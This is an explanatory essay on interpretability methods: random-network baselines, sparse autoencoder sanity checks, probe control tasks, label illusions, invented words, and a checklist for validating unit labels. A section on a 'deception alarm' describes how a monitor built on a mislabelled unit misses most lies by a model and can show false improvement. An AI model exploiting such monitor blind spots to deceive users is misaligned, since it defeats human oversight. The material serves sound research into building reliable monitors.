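Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each unit's firing was spread across different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained network but stayed low in the random networks. Only the trained network had units that fired on many different tokens and whose labels still predicted their firing well.

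In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion of the paper, one commenter argues that the scores are similar because of single-token units, which are the easiest to label. The discussion also quotes a check that Anthropic ran in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. The SAE had many single-token units, and others that fired on seemingly arbitrary pieces of code or similar text. The researchers could not make sense of the second group, and concluded that training creates richer structure than the tokens alone provide.

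Heap and colleagues agree that SAEs may find more in trained networks than in random ones. Their result gives reason to distrust average label scores, but it is a much weaker objection to particular units. Nothing in a random network would make one unit fire on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it.

### Comparing a probe with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B randomised copies, and then calculates

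p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 7 of 100 random copies match the trained network, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. With 20 copies, p can be as low as 1/21, just under the threshold, so the test doesn't need much compute.

The paper applied this test to probes, using 100 random copies each time. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than guessing at every layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did better than probes on random copies only in the middle layers.

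The third test used probes that predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia 160M, a smaller language model. A probe could already account for about 45 per cent of the variation in location using the model's token vectors, before any layer had processed them. After the vectors passed through random layers, the figure was about 38 per cent. The trained layers improved on this, and the difference was clear by the last layers. Still, a researcher who compared the probe only with guessing would have credited the layers with geographic information that was already in the token vectors.

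A layer that fails this test may still contain the information, because even a random network can preserve words such as "awful" that indicate a review's sentiment. The test shows whether the trained layers added anything that the probe can detect.

The paper argues that many of the better methods proposed to solve such problems without a new statistical framework are themselves statistical corrections, such as random baselines and limits on how complex a probe can be. It exempts exploratory work, which produces hypotheses for later testing.

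### Dictionaries with random parts

Another control keeps the trained network but prevents part of the SAE from learning. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. The first had fixed random directions, drawn to match the overall spread of the real activations. The second started with random directions, which training could rotate by at most about 37 degrees. In the third, random weights fixed the input pattern each entry responded to, and training could set only the firing threshold and the directions.

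The table shows results for one type of SAE with 73,728 entries, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The detection test picks the single unit that best identifies a concept, such as a profession or a programming language. Guessing scores 0.50. The editing test might, for example, replace parts of the activation for "Paris" with parts of the activation for "Tokyo". An edit scores well if it changes Paris's country to Japan but leaves its language as French.

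| SAE | Variation explained | Detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random ones | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random response patterns | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Labels for the second version also scored nearly as well as those for the fully trained SAE, at 0.88 against 0.90.

No single baseline tested by Korznikov and colleagues matches trained SAEs on every measure, so they overstate their results when they say that the baselines do. In 30 comparisons across three layers in two models, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variation every time. They were significantly better at detection in 21 of the comparisons and at editing in 20.

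The most successful baseline is also less random than it sounds. Its directions can move up to 37 degrees from where they started, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to the starting point, so they can learn a good deal. But when the researchers limited the movement to about 18 degrees, which lowers the maximum cosine to 0.31, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the detection score from 0.66 to 0.64. These two scores evidently depend little on whether the SAE has learned the right directions.

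One reason is that with 73,728 units in the dictionary, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, as some spots did in the salmon's brain. Another is that the unrestricted part of each SAE can learn to make good use of the random part.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When all the features were equally common, three of four types of SAE explained about 67 per cent of the variation but recovered almost none of the features, and one of them found only 3. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the features they were built from. The fourth type recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. With more realistic frequencies, the first three types recovered between 7 and 9 per cent and the fourth 43 per cent, mainly the most common features. Every dictionary had 3,200 entries, so a shortage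 of entries can't explain the failures.

### Probes that learn the category themselves

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may learn the researcher's category mostly from the labels rather than from the network. In the extreme case, it only needs to recognise each word and memorise its label.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Suppose the real task is to identify parts of speech, using the 45 tags in their data. The control task randomly gives each word in the vocabulary one of those tags, and the word keeps it wherever it appears, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. No linguistic pattern connects words to their tags, so a probe can only do well by memorising them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

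The table shows the results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model. The small network in the third row is the same as the one in the second, except that its middle layer has 10 neurons instead of 1,000.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Two-layer network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two-layer network, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

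The three probes are equally accurate, but the larger network also learned the meaningless tags almost perfectly, so its success on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo.

Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was 97.2 per cent accurate on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 per cent on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because that layer made individual words easier to recognise.

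Control tasks soon attracted criticism. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, so the task rewards pure memorisation and doesn't resemble language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. Its own probe reached 74.5 per cent accuracy on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real tags. That small gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other experiments in the paper indicated the opposite.

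An alternative is to measure how simple the link is between the activations and the correct tags. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov developed such a measure in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). It is based on the length of the message needed to send the tags to someone who already has the activations. If a simple rule connects the two, the message can be short, but if the probe has to memorise the tags, the message must cover nearly every word separately.

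Researchers now combine these ideas. Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes, comparing the results with those from random representations, and measuring description length where the probe's complexity matters. To test whether the network uses what a probe finds, researchers can remove the probe's direction from the activations, or replace an activation's component along that direction with the component from another input.

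*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) shows why the last step is needed. The researchers took activations from a model that was reasoning step by step and inserted them, one at a time, into a run where the same model had to answer immediately. They trained linear probes to distinguish the activations that led to the right answer from those that did not, ran control tasks, and tested each probe only on questions it had not seen. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, the probes ranked a helpful activation above an unhelpful one about 84 per cent of the time, on average over 25 tasks.

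The probes had found a real difference, but no single "helpful" direction worked for a whole task. When the researchers averaged such directions over a task and rotated the model's activation to point that way, accuracy stayed at 46 per cent, the same as without any change. Directions built separately for each question raised it to 85 per cent, although they came from activations already known to produce the right answer.

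### Reading only the strongest examples

Comparison with random networks doesn't protect against every mistake, and *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes one that affects trained networks. The researchers took several collections of text and listed the sentences in each that most strongly activated a single neuron. The sentences from one collection had an obvious theme, but those from another had a different, equally obvious one. Directions across many neurons had the same problem.

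To see how this can happen, suppose a unit's activation is the sum of two scores, one for how much a text is about music and one for how much it is about war.

| Collection | Strongest text | Music | War | Unit's strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert reviews | a piano recital | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Military history | a siege | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| General news | a military band's parade | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Someone with only the concert reviews would label the unit "music", while someone with only the military history would label it "war", and each label would predict the unit's firing almost perfectly in that collection. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to common collections covering only a small part of possible English, and partly to how BERT's activations are arranged. They recommend testing every label on more than one collection.

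Researchers have partly adopted this advice. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, the labelling model was still given only the 15 passages that activated a unit most strongly, but the scoring model was given passages that activated it at various strengths, along with random ones. This can show that a label fits only the strongest activations, though it can't reveal a second theme that is missing from the collection.

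### When no existing word fits

Some units may have definite content that no existing word describes. In *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue that people and networks have different concepts, and that researchers should therefore invent new words. Some would name network concepts that people need to learn, and others would name human concepts that networks need to learn. A useful word would be general enough to apply in many contexts but specific enough to convey something precise.

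Researchers teach a model a new word by adding a token to its vocabulary and training only that token's vector, using examples of the behaviour the word should stand for. One new word let them control the length of a model's answers, and another made the answers more varied.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues extended this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), with words for flattery, incorrect answers and other concepts. They also asked the model to explain the new words. To check an explanation, they put it in a prompt in place of the new word and measured whether it had the same effect. Some explanations contained ordinary words that seemed unrelated to the concept but changed the model's behaviour in a similar way, so a person reading those explanations would have misunderstood them.

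A new word may impose a category as much as an old one does. In these experiments the researchers chose the concepts and the examples, so the words stood for human categories. If a model learns to flatter on cue, that doesn't show that it already had a separate category for flattery. Yang and colleagues' image network learned to separate random halves of a class, and a language model might likewise learn a word for an arbitrary set of answers. A control task could test this by teaching the model a word for a random selection of answers. If that word worked as well as the word for flattery, we could infer little about the model's own categories from the flattery word's success.

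*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) accepts that interpretability may require new words, but warns against projecting human concepts onto unfamiliar structure. It compares this to topic modelling, where a program sorts documents into clusters by the words they contain, and people then give meaningful names to clusters that may be arbitrary.

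Labelling a unit with an invented word avoids misleading associations, such as the suggestion of intent in "deception". The word has no meaning to people until they study the unit's examples. If they still can't predict what else will activate the unit after studying them, the word only identifies the unit, as a serial number would.

People can sometimes learn a network's category without having a word for it. Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters by showing them positions and the program's moves. The grandmasters then did better on new positions that illustrated the same concepts. This is good evidence that the examples shared something people could learn.

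### A "deception" alarm

A wrong label matters most when people act on it. Suppose a company wants to use a unit labelled "deception" to catch a model lying to users. The unit might respond to deception as a topic, and fire when the model summarises a spy novel or explains how phishing works. Templeton and colleagues, who found several units related to deception, warned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying differ.

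A careless test would not reveal the difference. If the company compared 100 stories about liars with 100 recipes, the unit might fire on 95 of the stories and one of the recipes, giving a balanced accuracy of 97 per cent.

Suppose the model gives a million answers, of which 1,000 are deceptive. Three per cent of answers are about deception, and deceptive answers are no more likely to be about it than honest ones. The table compares this unit with one that responds to lying itself, firing on 90 per cent of deceptive answers and 1 per cent of honest ones. All the figures are invented.

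| What the unit responds to | Deceptive answers flagged | Honest answers flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception as a topic | 30 | 29,970 | 0.1% |
| Lying | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |

Even the second unit produces about 11 false alarms for every correct one, because lies are rare. Reviewers might accept that, since they would find most of the lies. The first unit is useless because flagging answers at random would be right just as often, and it misses 97 per cent of the lies.

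The missed lies are probably more dangerous than the wasted work. A company that trusts the label will take the absence of an alarm as a sign that the model is being honest. If it suppresses the unit, the model may stop mentioning deception but lie as often as before, and the monitor will show an improvement. The company can expose the mistake by testing the unit on text that either discusses deception or is deceptive, but not both, such as an honest summary of a spy novel and a deliberately false answer about tides.

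### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue for a division of labour in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025). Three of them later wrote *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*.

If researchers know which concept they want to detect and have examples of it, they can train a probe for that concept. An SAE isn't trained to find that particular concept, so its closest unit may be too broad, too narrow or about something related. If researchers don't know what they are looking for, they have no examples to train a probe on, but an SAE can suggest possibilities, such as what might distinguish headlines people click on from those they ignore.

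Peng and colleagues argue that this distinction explains why published results on SAEs seem to conflict. The disappointing results mostly concern detecting or steering known concepts, while the encouraging ones concern discovery. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, one of the disappointing studies, tested SAEs as detectors under four difficult conditions, including scarce examples and incorrect training labels. SAEs sometimes outperformed ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding them to those methods gave no consistent advantage.

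For the deception alarm, this suggests training a probe on honest and deceptive answers. Real examples of deception are hard to find, since the company is looking for lies it hasn't detected. Staged lies are easier to collect, but a probe might learn to recognise the staging. The company could use an SAE to find unusual answers for people to check, then train the probe on any real lies among them.

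Discoveries still need to be tested. On this view, Wang and colleagues used an SAE well when they searched for and found the "toxic persona" unit. Using that unit as a warning signal also requires comparing it with a probe trained for the purpose.

### An order for the checks

The first of the checks below tests whether there is a finding to explain, and the last tests whether a label is good enough for a particular use. This order saves work, because there is little point in locating the boundary of a unit that disappears when someone retrains the SAE. A company that only wants an alarm can concentrate on checks 3, 4 and 7. Someone who claims that the network itself has the category needs the first six.

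A failed check is conclusive only for the tests the researcher ran. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

| Check | A pass shows | A fail shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat the analysis on randomised networks and on SAEs with random parts. For a probe, add a control task. | Training the network, and the learned parts of the tool, contributed to the result. | The input, the probe or the number of units searched could explain the result. The information may still be present. |
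| 2. Retrain the SAE with different random starts, sizes and limits on active entries. | The unit doesn't depend on one run or setting. | The unit may be one of several possible divisions, such as a tile on a curved surface, or the SAE may have missed a real feature. |
| 3. Read examples from the whole range of strengths and from several collections of text. | The label covers the unit's ordinary firing. | The label describes only the strongest firings or one collection. |
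| 4. Test cases on which rival labels disagree. | The rivals tested are worse descriptions. | The label is wrong, too broad or too narrow, or no existing word fits. |
| 5. Vary the input in small steps across the supposed boundary, and measure the network's activations as well as the unit. | A jump in the activations that stays in place across tools and contexts is evidence that the network divides the range there. | If the steps are fine enough and the activations change evenly, the boundary comes from the tool or the interpreter. |
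| 6. Change the unit within its normal range, and compare the effect with equally large changes in random directions. | The network can use the unit in the way the label predicts. | The network may not use the unit, or other units may do the same job. |
| 7. Try the unit on the intended task, with a realistic share of rare cases, against a simple probe. | The unit is good enough for that task and worth using. | The probe is the better choice, even if the label is correct. |
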